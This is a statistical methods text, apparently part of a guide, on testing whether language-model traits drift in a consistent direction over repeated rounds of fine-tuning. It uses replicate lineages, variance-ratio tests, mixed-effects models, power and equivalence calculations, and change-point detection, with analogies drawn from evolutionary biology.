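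Kishino and colleagues suggest that many different weight settings produce the same outputs, so the weights can wander while behaviour barely changes. Fluctuations in behaviour that fade within 1,000 steps would flatten the slope, as measurement noise does, so a low slope does not prove that nothing accumulates. Rounds of fine-tuning may behave differently from one long training run. Still, the large gap between the two slopes is a good reason not to substitute distance in weights for trait scores.

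### Mutation-accumulation experiments

Geneticists measure both the average change and the growth of variance in *mutation-accumulation* experiments. They breed many separate lines from the same ancestors and choose the parents at random, which largely removes natural selection. The lines acquire different mutations, so the variance between them grows. If mutations tend to be harmful, average fitness also falls.

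*Selection for Robustness in Mutagenized RNA Viruses* describes an experiment in which researchers started 24 lineages from each of two virus clones and propagated them for about 25 generations. For both clones, average fitness fell and the variance between lineages rose. The clone that lost more fitness also had the larger increase in variance.

If each generation brings an average of U new mutations, each changing fitness by a, mean fitness changes by Ua per generation and the variance between lines grows by Ua². The *Bateman–Mukai method* estimates a by dividing the variance growth by the mean change, and U by dividing the squared mean change by the variance growth. When effects differ in size, it overestimates the average effect and underestimates the number of mutations.

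In the running example with a mean step of 1, the step variance is 4, so the method gives a = 4 and U = 0.25. The lineages would have the same mean and variance per round if the trait jumped by 4 points at random times, about once every four rounds. An evaluator could then check whether the scores show a few large jumps, which might be traceable to particular batches of data.

The method divides by the change in the mean, so it fails when the mean hardly changes. *Invariance (?) of Mutational Parameters for Relative Fitness* applied it to ten groups of lines of the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*. In two groups with almost no change in mean fitness, the method estimated that the average mutation reduced fitness by more than 180%, which is impossible.

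#### A frozen control

In *An estimate of fitness reduction from mutation accumulation in a mammal*, Chebib, Jonas and colleagues (2024) kept 55 lines of inbred mice for 21 generations by mating brothers with sisters. They had also frozen embryos descended from the same founding pair. At generation 16, they thawed the embryos and bred 20 control lines from them, which they measured alongside the others.

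Litter size rose by 13.5% over the experiment, apparently because something in the environment raised it by more than mutations lowered it. Litters in the experimental lines were 3.6% smaller than those in the controls born over the same period, although the 95% interval for that difference included zero. A trend test would have suggested instead that accumulated mutations made the mice more fertile. Tails became 5.0% shorter over the experiment but were only 1.1% shorter than in the controls, so most of that change was probably environmental too.

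For trait scores, rescoring the round 0 model in every session serves the same purpose.

Even 55 mouse lines gave imprecise estimates of variance growth. Chebib and colleagues expressed the new genetic variance per generation as a share of the ordinary variance among the mice. Using only differences between lines, they estimated 0.44% for tail length, with a 95% interval from 0.27% to 1.6%. For litter size the estimate was about zero, with an interval from −0.40% to 0.92%.

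The estimated slope can also depend on the assay. *Spontaneous Mutation Accumulation in Multiple Strains of the Green Alga, Chlamydomonas reinhardtii* regressed mean fitness on the number of generations in two separate fitness assays. Both showed a significant decline, but the first slope was 2.7 times as steep as the second. The assays covered slightly different sets of strains, which may explain some of the difference.

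An evaluator can also copy the random choice of parents by running some lineages without a quality filter on their training data. Any shared direction in those lineages must come from something other than the filter. If only the filtered lineages move in the same direction, the filter is the likely cause.

### The variance-ratio test

Lo and MacKinlay (1988), in *Stock Market Prices Do Not Follow Random Walks*, turned the linear growth of variance into a test for a single series. If steps are independent, the variance of a change over q rounds is q times the variance of a change over one round. The *variance ratio* is

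VR(q) = Var(y(t) − y(t−q)) / (q × Var(y(t) − y(t−1)))

It is 1 for a random walk without measurement noise. In terms of the correlations between changes,

VR(q) = 1 + 2 × [(1 − 1/q)ρ(1) + (1 − 2/q)ρ(2) + … + (1/q)ρ(q−1)]

where ρ(k) is the correlation between one-round changes k rounds apart. Positive correlations raise the ratio above 1, and negative ones lower it.

Lo and MacKinlay used 1,216 weeks of US stock prices from 1962 to 1985. For an index that weighted every stock equally, the correlation between returns in neighbouring weeks was 0.30, so the two-week variance ratio was about 1.3. They rejected the random walk for the full period and every subperiod, with a test that allows volatility to change over time. Individual stocks' returns, unlike the index's, were generally negatively correlated from week to week. A composite trait score could likewise behave differently from its components.

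#### Independence and direction

The test subtracts the average change before calculating the variances, so directed drift with independent steps also gives a ratio of 1. Rejecting the null hypothesis means the changes are correlated, and failing to reject it gives no information about whether their mean is zero.

The test cannot detect a random step that repeats every round, as with the replayed seeds in *Break Step*, because it subtracts that step along with the mean. Running several lineages with different seeds would reveal the problem, because each would keep moving in its own direction.

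If an analyst doesn't subtract the mean, the ratio mixes direction with correlation. In the running example with a mean step of 1, the average squared change is 49.5 over five rounds and 9.5 over one. The ratio is 49.5/(5 × 9.5), or 1.04, which looks like an undirected random walk because direction raises the ratio about as much as measurement noise lowers it.

#### The effect of measurement noise

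Even with the mean subtracted, noise lowers the ratio. The variance of a one-round change in the running example is 4 + 4.5 = 8.5, and that of a five-round change is 20 + 4.5 = 24.5. The five-round ratio is

VR(5) = 24.5 / (5 × 8.5) = 0.58

although the true trait follows a random walk. A perfectly measured trait that had settled into mean reversion with b = 0.72 would give the same ratio. An evaluator could therefore conclude that a trait loses 28% of its distance from a fixed level every round when there is no pull at all.

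Subtracting 2v from both variances fixes this, giving 20/(5 × 4) = 1. Very long intervals would also separate the two explanations, because the ratio levels off at σ²/(σ² + 2v), or 0.47 here, with noise but continues towards zero under mean reversion.

A ten-round lineage is much too short for either conclusion. It contains six overlapping five-round changes, and at most two of them do not overlap. For T changes, the large-sample standard error of the ratio under an undirected or directed walk without noise is

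√(2(2q − 1)(q − 1) / (3qT))

For q = 5 and T = 10, the standard error of the variance ratio is 0.69, so a ratio of 0.58 is well within the range expected by chance. An evaluator would need more than 100 rounds before 0.58 differed significantly from 1. *The Size and Power of the Variance Ratio Test in Finite Samples* (Lo and MacKinlay, 1988) reports simulations in which the test was more reliable than the Dickey–Fuller test when volatility changed, and as powerful against mean reversion if the analyst chose a suitable interval. These are good reasons to prefer the test for long series, but they do not help with ten rounds.

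### Distance from the starting model

Many measures of change give only a model's distance from its starting point. This distance starts at zero and cannot be negative, so it tends to rise even when the steps have no direction. In the running example with a mean step of zero, the expected absolute change in score is 2.3 points after one round, 3.9 after five and 5.3 after ten. A regression on these averages would have a positive slope even though the signed changes average zero.

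The rise becomes more regular when the distance combines many traits. Suppose 100 independent traits each follow an undirected walk with a step standard deviation of 2. Without measurement noise, the combined distance is about 20 points after one round and 63 after ten. Random movements across 100 traits rarely cancel, so even in the tenth round about 95% of lineages move further from the start. If this distance rises smoothly in nearly every lineage, that is therefore not evidence that the lineages share a direction.

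The shape of the curve depends on how distance is measured. *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a common measure of how much two models' output probabilities differ, behaves roughly like a squared distance in the comparisons by Kishino and colleagues. If log-probabilities follow a random walk, the divergence from the starting model grows linearly with the number of rounds t, while an ordinary distance grows as √t. A straight line on a chart of divergence may therefore look like directed drift even when it comes from a random walk.

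A better check compares the average squared distance over one interval with the average over an interval twice as long. The average doubles for an undirected walk and quadruples for steady drift with no random steps. The evaluator can also keep the signed scores to see whether the lineages moved in the same direction.

#### SAHOO's Goal Drift Index

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, use a distance of this kind to monitor what they call recursive self-improvement. They ran Qwen3-8B on 189 coding, mathematics and truthfulness tasks for up to 20 cycles each, putting feedback on each answer into an improvement prompt for the next attempt. The paper describes the result as an improved model but gives no step that changes its weights. Because the cycles are prompted revisions rather than rounds of fine-tuning, they cannot show how training changes a trait.

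The *Goal Drift Index* is a weighted sum of four differences between current and original answers. The weights are 0.38 for meaning, 0.29 for the distribution of answers, 0.21 for structure and 0.12 for vocabulary. None of the four differences can be negative, so the index can rise when an answer gets longer or shorter, and when a mistake is corrected or introduced.

Straight lines fitted to the index had an average slope of 0.0509 per cycle, which Sahoo and colleagues call mild upward drift. The index rose in only 68 of the 189 tasks and was flat or falling in the other 121, so the rising tasks must have had an average slope of at least 0.14. At that rate, the index would go from zero past the paper's alarm threshold of 0.44 within four cycles. The overall average reflects steep rises in a minority of tasks, so it poorly predicts what a typical task would do over 20 cycles.

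Curves averaged over tasks support this reading. The index rises at first, then levels off at roughly 0.35 to 0.40 by cycles 3 to 5. An undirected walk would normally keep spreading, so the plateau is more consistent with mean reversion, or with successive answers that all differ from the first by about the same amount without building on one another. Two fresh answers from the unprompted starting model would also differ at the study's sampling temperature of 0.707, so an evaluator could calculate the index for such a pair to tell how much of the plateau is ordinary variation.

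The paper also gives a bound on expected drift and concludes that drift grows no faster than the square root of the number of cycles when the average change in quality is near zero. The bound does not establish this, because it adds up the absolute size of every change, and that total grows in proportion to the number of cycles even if rises and falls balance. Square-root growth is right for the typical net change after independent steps.

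#### Changes between releases

*The Moving Target* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured absolute change between public releases of chat models. It tested three generations each of Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma on five benchmarks for truthfulness, fairness and safety, using 200 questions per benchmark and three prompt templates. A new generation can differ from the previous one in its original training data, architecture and size, so a release is a much bigger change than a round of fine-tuning.

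Scores changed by an average of 8.00 points, up or down, from one release to the next. When Fan and colleagues simulated models whose true accuracy never changed, the average was 2.22 points. The simulation ignores some correlations between answers, but a gap that large is good evidence that the models changed. The result supports their conclusion that developers should test each new release instead of carrying old scores forward. It does not show a direction, since an undirected walk would also produce large absolute changes, and 47.5% of the observed changes were decreases.

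The published scores allow a rough check for direction. The signed change averages +2.3 points per release. The averages by release line are +7.3 for Yi, −3.2 for Qwen, +1.2 for Mistral and +4.0 for Gemma. Treating the four lines as replicates gives a standard error of 2.2 points, so the scores give little evidence of a common upward movement.

The growth of squared change is also inconclusive. The average squared change over two releases is 1.6 times the average over one, compared with 2 for an undirected walk and 4 for a steady direction. The ratio is below 2, a possible sign of mean reversion, only because Qwen's score on BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, rose by 24.3 points and then fell by 22.0. Without that pair of changes, the ratio is 2.1.

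For truthfulness, the result depends on the choice of null hypothesis. Scores fell by an average of 3.1 points per release, and Fan and colleagues give a 95% interval from −4.5 to −1.7. That interval covers only the uncertainty in counting correct answers from these models. The standard error based on variation among the four release lines is 3.1 points, as large as the average fall. The tested models did become less accurate on average, but the scores give little reason to expect another fall in the next release.

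## Replicate lineages and mixed-effects models

A single lineage gives only one net change, and its few steps allow only a rough estimate of how much change chance alone could have produced. Replicate lineages repeat the whole process with fresh random draws, so the evaluator can see how much the outcome varies.

Animal breeding shows how misleading a single lineage can be. Falconer (1973), in *Replicated selection for body weight in mice*, divided one strain into six replicates and bred a heavy line, a light line and an unselected control from each. Realized heritability, the response per unit of selection applied, averaged 40% in the heavy lines and 33% in the light ones, and both averages changed very steadily for ten generations. But individual lines ranged from 25% to 46% among the heavy lines and from 16% to 50% among the light ones. The standard error calculated from this spread was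 more than twice the one from the usual regression. A breeder with only one heavy and one light line could have concluded that selection works far better in one direction, but across all six replicates the difference was not significant.

### More answers from the same lineage

Scoring more answers cannot replace running more lineages, because all the answers from one lineage share the same random steps. Treating those answers as independent replicates when testing for an effect is called pseudoreplication, a term Hurlbert (1984) introduced in *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments*. He found it in 48% of the ecological field experiments he surveyed that used significance tests.

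One of his examples is a herbicide that has no effect on beetles. An ecologist sprays half of a field and compares it with the other half, but the halves already differ slightly, with 52 and 50 beetles per square metre. With three samples from each half, a standard test falsely detects an effect 6% of the time. With 30 samples from each half the rate is 16%, and with 300 it is 88%. The rate rises because larger samples measure the difference between the halves more precisely, and the herbicide did not cause that difference. If the ecologist instead assigns many small plots to the two treatments at random, the false-alarm rate stays at 5% however many plots there are.

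An evaluator makes the same mistake by comparing one filtered lineage with one unfiltered lineage on thousands of answers. Treating successive rounds of a lineage as independent replicates is *temporal* pseudoreplication, in Hurlbert's terms. In the *sacrificial* kind, the researcher has true replicates but pools their data. Hurlbert's invented example tests whether foxes affect the sex ratio of small rodents, using two plots per condition. The plots are 63% and 56% male in one condition and 60% and 43% in the other. Pooling the animals gives 61% against 44%, a significant difference, but three-quarters of all the animals came from the 43% plot. Averaging the plots gives 59.5% against 51.5%, and two plots per condition are far too few to tell that difference from chance.

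Answers can also cluster by prompt. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) treats the prompt as its unit of analysis, because answers to one prompt share its topic and difficulty. For one of its measurements, counting every answer as independent would have inflated the sample size more than a hundredfold. This approach supports conclusions about how the trained models would respond to other prompts, but not about what would happen if the models were trained again.

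*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) measured the variation between training runs by repeating a fine-tuning recipe with only the random seed changed. The seed set the starting values of the added weights and the order of the data. This variation was about twice the sampling variation that researchers usually report.

Schank and Koehnle, in *Pseudoreplication is a pseudoproblem*, object that pseudoreplication became, with very little critical analysis, a standard for accepting or rejecting research. A blanket rule against repeated measurements would go too far. Even Hurlbert recommends taking several samples per unit where they improve the measurement, as long as the test does not count them as extra units.

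### One number per lineage

The simplest valid analysis reduces each lineage to one number and compares those numbers. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for computing researchers, calls this the safe default for a student project. Here the number can be the lineage's net change divided by the number of rounds, or its regression slope. The evaluator then applies a one-sample t-test:

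t = average slope / (standard deviation of the slopes / √L)

where L is the number of lineages and the statistic has L − 1 degrees of freedom. The test does not need to know the step variance or the measurement variance, because both contribute to the spread between lineages.

Suppose eight lineages of ten rounds have net changes of 14, 3, 17, −2, 9, 12, 21 and 6 points. The average is 10, or 1 point per round. The standard deviation is 7.6, so the standard error is 2.7 points, or 0.27 per round. That gives t = 3.7 and a p-value of 0.7%, with a 95% confidence interval for the mean step from 0.4 to 1.6. Only three of these lineages moved more than the 13.1 points needed for significance in a single-lineage test, and one moved in the opposite direction from the average.

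In the running example, the standard error of the mean step is 0.67 points per round for one lineage and 0.67/√8, or 0.24, for eight. If the mean step is 1 point per round, the t-test with eight lineages has about a 95% chance of detecting the direction. Its power falls to 83% with six lineages, 71% with five and 32% with three. Three lineages do no better than one lineage whose variances the evaluator already knows, because a standard deviation estimated from three numbers is so uncertain. Five lineages is a realistic number, and *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* used five seeds per condition over ten generations.

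#### A shared starting score

These figures assume that each lineage has its own measurement of the starting model. Usually the evaluator scores round 0 once and subtracts that score from every lineage's final score. If the starting score is 2 points too low, all eight net changes are then 2 points too high. Averaging over lineages cannot remove the error, and the standard error rises from 0.24 to

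√((4/10 + 2.25/100)/8 + 2.25/100) = 0.27

A shared error moves every lineage by the same amount, so the t-test cannot detect it. The test estimates a standard error of about 0.23, and its false-alarm rate rises from 5% to about 9%. Scoring the round 0 model eight times, with fresh answers each time, brings the true standard error back to 0.24. The evaluator can also measure each lineage from round 1 onward, which loses one step and gives a standard error of 0.25.

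#### Lineages that are not independent

The test also assumes that the lineages are independent, so each needs its own seeds and its own training data. In *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It* (2026), eight models write text for a common pool, then all train on it. An unusual batch of text affects all eight, so the whole group is a single replicate. Most conditions had two such groups, started from different seeds, and some had one. The study compares the effects of its conditions with the distance between two groups that differ only in their seed. This is a useful check, but a t-test on two groups would need a t of 12.7 for significance at the 5% level.

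### Building the mixed-effects model

A t-test on slopes soundly tests the average direction, but it does not show whether the lineages differ because they have different mean steps or only by chance. A *mixed-effects model* separates these sources of variation by combining *fixed effects*, which are the same for every lineage, with *random effects*, which vary between lineages or questions and come from a common distribution.

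Suppose lineage i answers question q in round t. The full model for the score of that answer is

y = β₀ + βt + aᵢ + bᵢt + u_q + g_q t + Wᵢ(t) + e

The fixed part, β₀ + βt, is a straight line whose slope β is the mean step μ that the evaluator wants to test.

The lineage intercept aᵢ lets lineages start at different levels. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) uses similar intercepts when estimating training costs, because the checkpoints of one run are repeated measurements of that run. If every lineage starts from exactly the same model, their starting levels don't differ and the term should be dropped.

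The lineage slope bᵢ is the difference between lineage i's mean step and the overall average. Its variance is τ², as in the growth law for variance between lineages. Such a lasting difference could arise if each lineage had its own fixed set of prompts.

The question effect u_q allows some questions to produce higher scores than others. If every model answers the same questions, these differences cancel when the evaluator compares rounds. The question slope g_q does not cancel, because it lets the trait grow faster on some questions than on others. Questions are *crossed* with lineages, meaning every lineage answers every question. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), for example, fitted separate random intercepts for participants and questions to 29,140 scores in a crossed design.

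Whether questions should be random effects depends on the claim. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) treats questions and prompt wordings as random because its conclusions are meant to cover all the questions and wordings that researchers might have drawn. It treats models as fixed because researchers usually choose them deliberately. An evaluator who cares only about one established set of questions can treat the questions as fixed.

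The random-walk term Wᵢ(t) is the sum of the lineage's random steps up to round t. As in the joint version of Hunt's likelihood, its covariance between rounds s and t depends only on the earlier one:

Cov(Wᵢ(s), Wᵢ(t)) = σ² × min(s, t)

With σ² = 4, rounds 3 and 8 have a covariance of 12, and rounds 7 and 8 have a covariance of 28. Scores from neighbouring late rounds are strongly correlated, so they add little information about direction. The last term, e, is independent noise in the answer. If a shared factor such as server state affects all the answers from one scoring session, the model should include another random effect for that session.

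#### A formula in R

Most researchers fit such models in the statistical language R. In the notation of its lme4 package, the part of a bracket before the vertical bar lists what varies and the part after it lists the groups. Conklin (2025), in *Information Structure in Mappings*, used the formula

`ood_acc ~ IV + (1 + Epoch | Seed)`

for 20 neural networks that differed in their random initialisation. It relates accuracy on unfamiliar inputs to a measure of language structure, IV, while each seed has its own level and its own slope over training epochs. This is a precedent for letting the slope over training time vary by seed, although Conklin was not testing for a trend. The formula has no overall slope for epochs, so it assumes that the seeds' slopes average zero. A test for directed drift has to include that slope.

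lme4's basic notation has no random-walk term, but glmmTMB, another R package, has a structure called `propto` that takes a known covariance matrix and estimates one number that multiplies it. For the random walk, the matrix W contains min(s, t) for every pair of rounds, and the number is σ². The full formula is

`score ~ round + (1 + round | lineage) + (1 + round | question) + propto(0 + round_f | lineage, W)`

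Here `round` is the round number, and `round_f` is the same number stored as an ordered category. If the lineages share a starting model, `(0 + round | lineage)` replaces the first bracket. The software cannot handle round 0's variance of zero in W, so the evaluator replaces it with a very small positive number. According to glmmTMB's manual, people often leave out categories with missing data or put categories in the wrong order. Either mistake would attach the wrong covariances to the rounds.

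### Leaving out a source of variation

Random intercepts alone do not account for repeated measurements when the quantity of interest is a slope, though many researchers include only these and assume they are enough. *Conclusions beyond support* (Schielzeth and Forstmeier, 2008) demonstrates the problem with simulations of 30 animals whose slopes differed but averaged zero. With only random intercepts in the model, the average slope was significant in 23% of one set of simulations and in about 10% of another with fewer measurements per animal. Adding random slopes lowered both rates to 5%.

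Random steps cause the same problem even when all lineages have the same mean step. In the running example with eight undirected lineages, the average slope has a standard deviation of 0.24. A model with only random intercepts estimates the slope's standard error at about 0.11, because it treats deviations from the line as independent between rounds. The resulting test has a false-alarm rate of nearly 40%.

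Adding random slopes but no random walk to the model largely fixes the test of the average direction. With equally long lineages, the software then compares the average slope with the spread between slopes, as the t-test does. But the random slopes also include variation from the random walk, which distorts the model's other estimates. In the running example, the lineages' mean steps would seem to vary with a standard deviation of about 0.64 points per round, although the true value of τ is zero.

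This matters for prediction. If the lineages really differed that much in direction, their standard deviation after a hundred rounds would be about 64 points, which is more than a 100-point scale allows, compared with 20 points for a random walk. A developer who picked the lineage with the lowest fitted slope would also expect it to keep its advantage, even though past luck has no effect on future steps in a random walk.

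A model that includes the random walk but omits the lineage slopes has the opposite risk. If τ is zero, all 80 steps in the eight lineages help estimate the step variance, and the power against a mean step of 1 rises from 95% to about 99%. But if τ is 0.5, the model gives a standard error of 0.24 when it should be 0.29, and the false-alarm rate is about 12%. The small gain in power is rarely worth that risk, so it is safer to test the direction with the t-test and use the mixed model to describe where the variation comes from.

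### Few lineages and failed fits

Mixed-model software often reports a t statistic that users compare with 1.96, the threshold for a normal distribution. This gives a false-alarm rate of about 9% with eight lineages, 12% with five, and 19% with three. The Satterthwaite and Kenward–Roger corrections estimate the appropriate degrees of freedom, and Kenward–Roger also adjusts the standard error. For equally long lineages with random slopes, both should give about L − 1 degrees of freedom, the same as the t-test.

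Ordinary maximum likelihood underestimates the variation between lineages because it does not account for the average slope being estimated from the same data. With five lineages, the estimated variance of the slopes is about a fifth too small. *Restricted maximum likelihood* (REML) corrects for this and is the better choice here. Even so, Schielzeth and Forstmeier warn that variances between individuals are hard to estimate from only a few individuals and tend to come out too low.

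With three undirected lineages in the running example, about one time in ten the fitted slopes will be so similar that the software sets their variance to zero. The model then has random intercepts but no random slopes, and its standard error is much too small. An evaluator who sees a slope variance of exactly zero should therefore use the t-test.

Some fits fail. *Review of RE covariance matrices (Σ)*, a set of teaching notes, fits a trend with correlated errors to 100 years of Nile flow measurements and gets two convergence warnings, meaning the software did not find a reliable best fit. A fit without warnings can still be uninformative. In a glmmTMB manual example with 25 observations of one series, the correlated part of the model accounts for almost all the scatter, leaving a residual standard deviation of 0.00006. A single lineage contains too little information to divide its scatter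 between random steps and noise.

When a fit fails, the evaluator can average the answers in each round and fix the measurement variance at the value found by scoring the same model twice. Removing an unnecessary lineage intercept also helps. Dropping the lineage slopes and the random walk would probably remove the warnings too, but it would bring back the 40% false-alarm rate.

If the evaluator tests several training conditions, she can pool their estimates of variation. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) trained small language models in 16 configurations, one of them five times and the other 15 twice each. Each configuration has too few runs to estimate random variation well by itself, but pooling them provides 4 + 15 = 19 degrees of freedom. Five conditions with three lineages each would provide ten degrees of freedom. In the running example, pooling would raise the power for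 each condition from 32% to about 65%, provided that lineages vary about equally in all five. The study reports that its errors may be correlated because the configurations used the same streams of training data.

### Lineages that share a seeded model

Experiments on repeated fine-tuning often train a trait into a model and then run several lineages from that seeded model. The lineages are *nested* within it, so they share whatever was unusual about its training. Running more of them will not show what a different seeded model would have done.

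Evolutionary biologists have a well-known design for this problem. In *Experimental Tests of the Roles of Adaptation, Chance, and History in Evolution*, Travisano, Mongold and colleagues (1995) began with 12 populations of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* that had evolved separately on glucose for 2,000 generations. They took one bacterium from each population, founded three new populations from it, and grew all 36 new populations on another sugar, maltose, for 1,000 generations.

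The design separates three influences on a trait. *Adaptation* changes the average of all 36 populations, *chance* produces differences among the three populations with the same founder, and *history* produces differences between founders that persist in their descendants. Fitness on maltose ended at similar levels whatever the founder, so adaptation had largely erased the effects of history. Cell size, which is only weakly related to fitness, depended more on history and chance.

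In fine-tuning, adaptation corresponds to the overall mean step, chance to the variation among lineages that start from the same seeded model, and history to the differences between seeded models. Convergence like that seen in fitness would again suggest mean reversion.

The mixed model needs one more random slope, this time for seeded models. Let its standard deviation be 0.5 points per round, and suppose the evaluator can afford 20 ten-round lineages:

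| Design | Standard error for these seeded models | Standard error for new seeded models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 seeded model, 20 lineages | 0.15 | 0.52 |
| 4 seeded models, 5 lineages each | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| 20 seeded models, 1 lineage each | 0.15 | 0.19 |

The evaluator could not calculate the 0.52 with only one seeded model, because she would have no data on how much seeded models differ. With four, she can average the lineages from each model and run a t-test with three degrees of freedom on the four averages.

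How far a researcher can generalise depends on which factors she varied. Several seeded models trained on the same examples support a claim about those examples and that base model. A claim about sycophancy in general would need several sets of examples, and a claim about language models in general would need several base models. *Fitness of evolving bacterial populations is contingent on deep and shallow history* separated the effects of two such factors in *E. coli*. The researchers took four natural strains, made three further versions of each by adding a beneficial mutation, and grew three populations of every version in each of four environments for 2,000 generations. Both the original strain and the added mutation affected later changes in fitness, but only the mutation's effect was predictable. Varying base models and seed data in the same crossed design would show whether a trait's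 direction depends on one, the other or the combination.

### Lineages, rounds or questions

With a fixed budget, an evaluator can run more lineages, run them for longer or ask more questions. If all lineages share one mean step and each has its own starting score, the variance of its estimate is

σ²/(LT) + 2v/(LT²)

where T is the number of rounds per lineage. The larger term depends only on LT, the total number of rounds trained. The table divides 80 rounds in different ways. Its last column gives the power of the t-test against a mean step of 1 when τ is zero.

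| Lineages × rounds | Standard error, τ = 0 | Standard error, τ = 0.5 | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 80 | 0.23 | 0.55 | no test possible |
| 4 × 20 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 82% |
| 8 × 10 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 95% |
| 16 × 5 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 97% |
| 40 × 2 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 94% |
| 80 × 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 86% |

Splitting the budget across lineages hardly improves the estimate itself when τ is zero. Falconer makes the same point about dividing a mouse population of fixed size into replicates, and says the benefit is being able to measure the random variation directly. That measurement is required for the t-test. Using more lineages also guards against differences in direction between them.

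Very short lineages have two drawbacks that the table leaves out. They are too short to show whether the movement slows down, and their results depend heavily on the starting score. If 16 five-round lineages share a single measurement of round 0, the standard error rises from 0.25 to 0.38. Using 8 to 16 lineages of five to ten rounds seems a good choice for the running example.

Collecting more answers per score helps much less than adding lineages. With eight ten-round lineages, doubling the number of answers per score would lower the standard error from 0.24 to 0.23, while doubling the number of lineages would lower it to 0.17. Keeping eight lineages and collecting only a fifth as many answers per score would raise it to just 0.28. An evaluator who spends heavily on scoring could therefore collect fewer answers and spend the savings on training more lineages.

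The exception is a claim about questions outside the test set. Suppose the mean step per round varies across questions with a standard deviation of 2 points. With 12 questions, the choice of questions alone adds a standard error of 2/√12, or 0.58, and adding lineages does not reduce it. With 180 questions it adds 0.15. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) makes this distinction in a study of agents trained in small simulated worlds. Using 30 training seeds, it separates variation between seeds, variation between maps and evaluation noise, then calculates how precise other combinations would be. The variation between maps matters only for claims about new maps, because it cancels out in comparisons on a fixed set.

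A pilot study can supply the variances for this calculation. *Beyond statistical significance* (2025) notes that resampling test items takes far fewer resources than training more models, but recommends doing both because both are needed to tell which source of variation is larger.

### Testing many traits

An evaluator who tests 20 unrelated traits at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the significance level by the number of tests, which gives 0.25% per trait. In the running example with eight lineages, the correction lowers the power for each trait from 95% to about 46%. Raising the power back above 80% requires twelve lineages.

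*Holm's method* gives the same protection with slightly more power. It compares the smallest p-value with 5%/20, the next with 5%/19 and so on, and stops at the first one that is too large. The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* is less strict because it limits the expected share of false discoveries among the significant results, which is reasonable for choosing which traits to study further. Holm's method is safer for claiming that one particular trait is rising. Alternatively, the evaluator can name that trait as the main outcome before training begins.

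Traits measured in the same lineages are rarely independent, since a step that makes a model more flattering may also make it more optimistic. A *sign-flip test* accounts for this dependence. If no trait has a direction and random steps are equally likely to go up or down, reversing all the changes in a lineage gives an equally probable result. With eight lineages, there are 256 (2⁸) ways to choose which to reverse. For each, the evaluator calculates every trait's t statistic and records the largest absolute value. A trait is significant if the absolute value of its actual t is among the largest 5% of these values. Five lineages are too few for this test because they give 32 combinations, so the p-value cannot fall below 6%.

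The power calculation should include whatever correction for multiple comparisons the evaluator plans to use. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, did this for a five-day study of people using personalised chatbots. They set the smallest effect of interest at 0.30 standard deviations, simulated 5,000 datasets and applied a Benjamini–Hochberg threshold to the tests. The simulations indicated that 380 people per condition would give at least 90% power. The same approach works for lineages, and the simulated data can include random steps, a shared starting score and correlated traits.

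### Showing that directed drift is small

To support the claim that a trait has no direction, the evaluator needs an *equivalence test*, because a non-significant result may only mean that the test lacked power. She first chooses a margin, which is the largest mean step that would be harmless. If a trait starts at 60, the limit is 80, and someone will review the model within 40 rounds, a reasonable margin is 0.5 points per round.

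The test then has to reject two null hypotheses, each at the 5% level: that the mean step is at least 0.5, and that it is at most −0.5. This is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the mean step lies between −0.5 and 0.5. Kaplan's bounds on the change between two models use the same idea, but here the interval has to account for variation between lineages.

Showing equivalence usually takes more data than detecting a large effect. With eight lineages, the 90% interval typically extends about 0.45 on either side of the estimate, so it fits inside the margin only if the estimate is very close to zero. Even if the true mean step is zero, the test succeeds only about 27% of the time. Raising that rate to 80% takes 17 lineages. With a margin of 1 point per round, the test succeeds about 97% of the time with eight lineages.

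A single ten-round lineage cannot support the claim at either margin. Even when the evaluator knows both variances, its 90% interval extends about 1.1 points on either side, which is too wide to fit within either margin. A mean step within the margin limits only the average movement. Individual lineages can still move past 80, so an evaluator worried about that limit should also report the step variance.

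## Finding a change point after the fact

The tests so far assume that the mean step and step variance stay constant across the lineage. Either can change partway through, for example when a developer switches to a new source of prompts at round 6. Once the series is finished, an evaluator can look back for the *change point*, the round at which the process changed. Detecting a change while training continues is a separate problem.

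### Jumps, bends and changes in scatter

A *jump in level* is a round in which the trait moves by an extra amount, then carries on as before from the new level. It appears as a single outlier among the round-to-round changes, with ordinary values on both sides. A single bad measurement instead produces two large consecutive changes with opposite signs, because the score comes back in the next round.

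A *change in mean step* alters the trend in the scores. When directed drift begins, the average change between rounds shifts from zero to μ and stays there, although no single change has to look unusual. A *change in step variance* doesn't affect that average, but it does affect how widely the scores wander. If the step standard deviation in the running example doubled to 4, the variance of the changes would rise from 8.5 to 20.5.

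In ten rounds, only a large jump is likely to show up. Suppose the evaluator knows both variances and suspects that directed drift began exactly halfway. The difference between the average change in the last five rounds and in the first five has a standard error of 1.46 points. She would detect an increase in the mean step from 0 to 1 only about 10% of the time, and would need about 130 rounds for 80% power. A change in step variance is no easier to detect. With five changes in each half, the two variances must differ by a factor of nearly ten for the difference to be significant, but doubling the step standard deviation raises the variance of the changes by a factor of only 2.4.

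A jump of 8 points, by contrast, is 2.7 times the standard deviation of a single change in score. Extra rounds make the estimate of a jump only slightly more precise, though. Romano, Rigaill and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Abrupt Changes in the Presence of Local Fluctuations and Autocorrelated Noise*, modelled a random walk with measurement noise and occasional jumps, and found that the information about a jump stays bounded however many observations lie on either side. Averaging nearby scores removes some of the noise, but not the trait's random step in the same round as the jump. At best, the estimated jump has a variance of √(σ⁴ + 4σ²v), which lowers its standard deviation from 2.9 points to 2.7 in the running example.

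### Scanning every round

If the evaluator had a reason to suspect round 7 before seeing the scores, she can fit the model with and without a change there and double the difference in log-likelihood. With one extra parameter, a result above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. In the running example, a jump would have to be about 5.7 points to reach that threshold.

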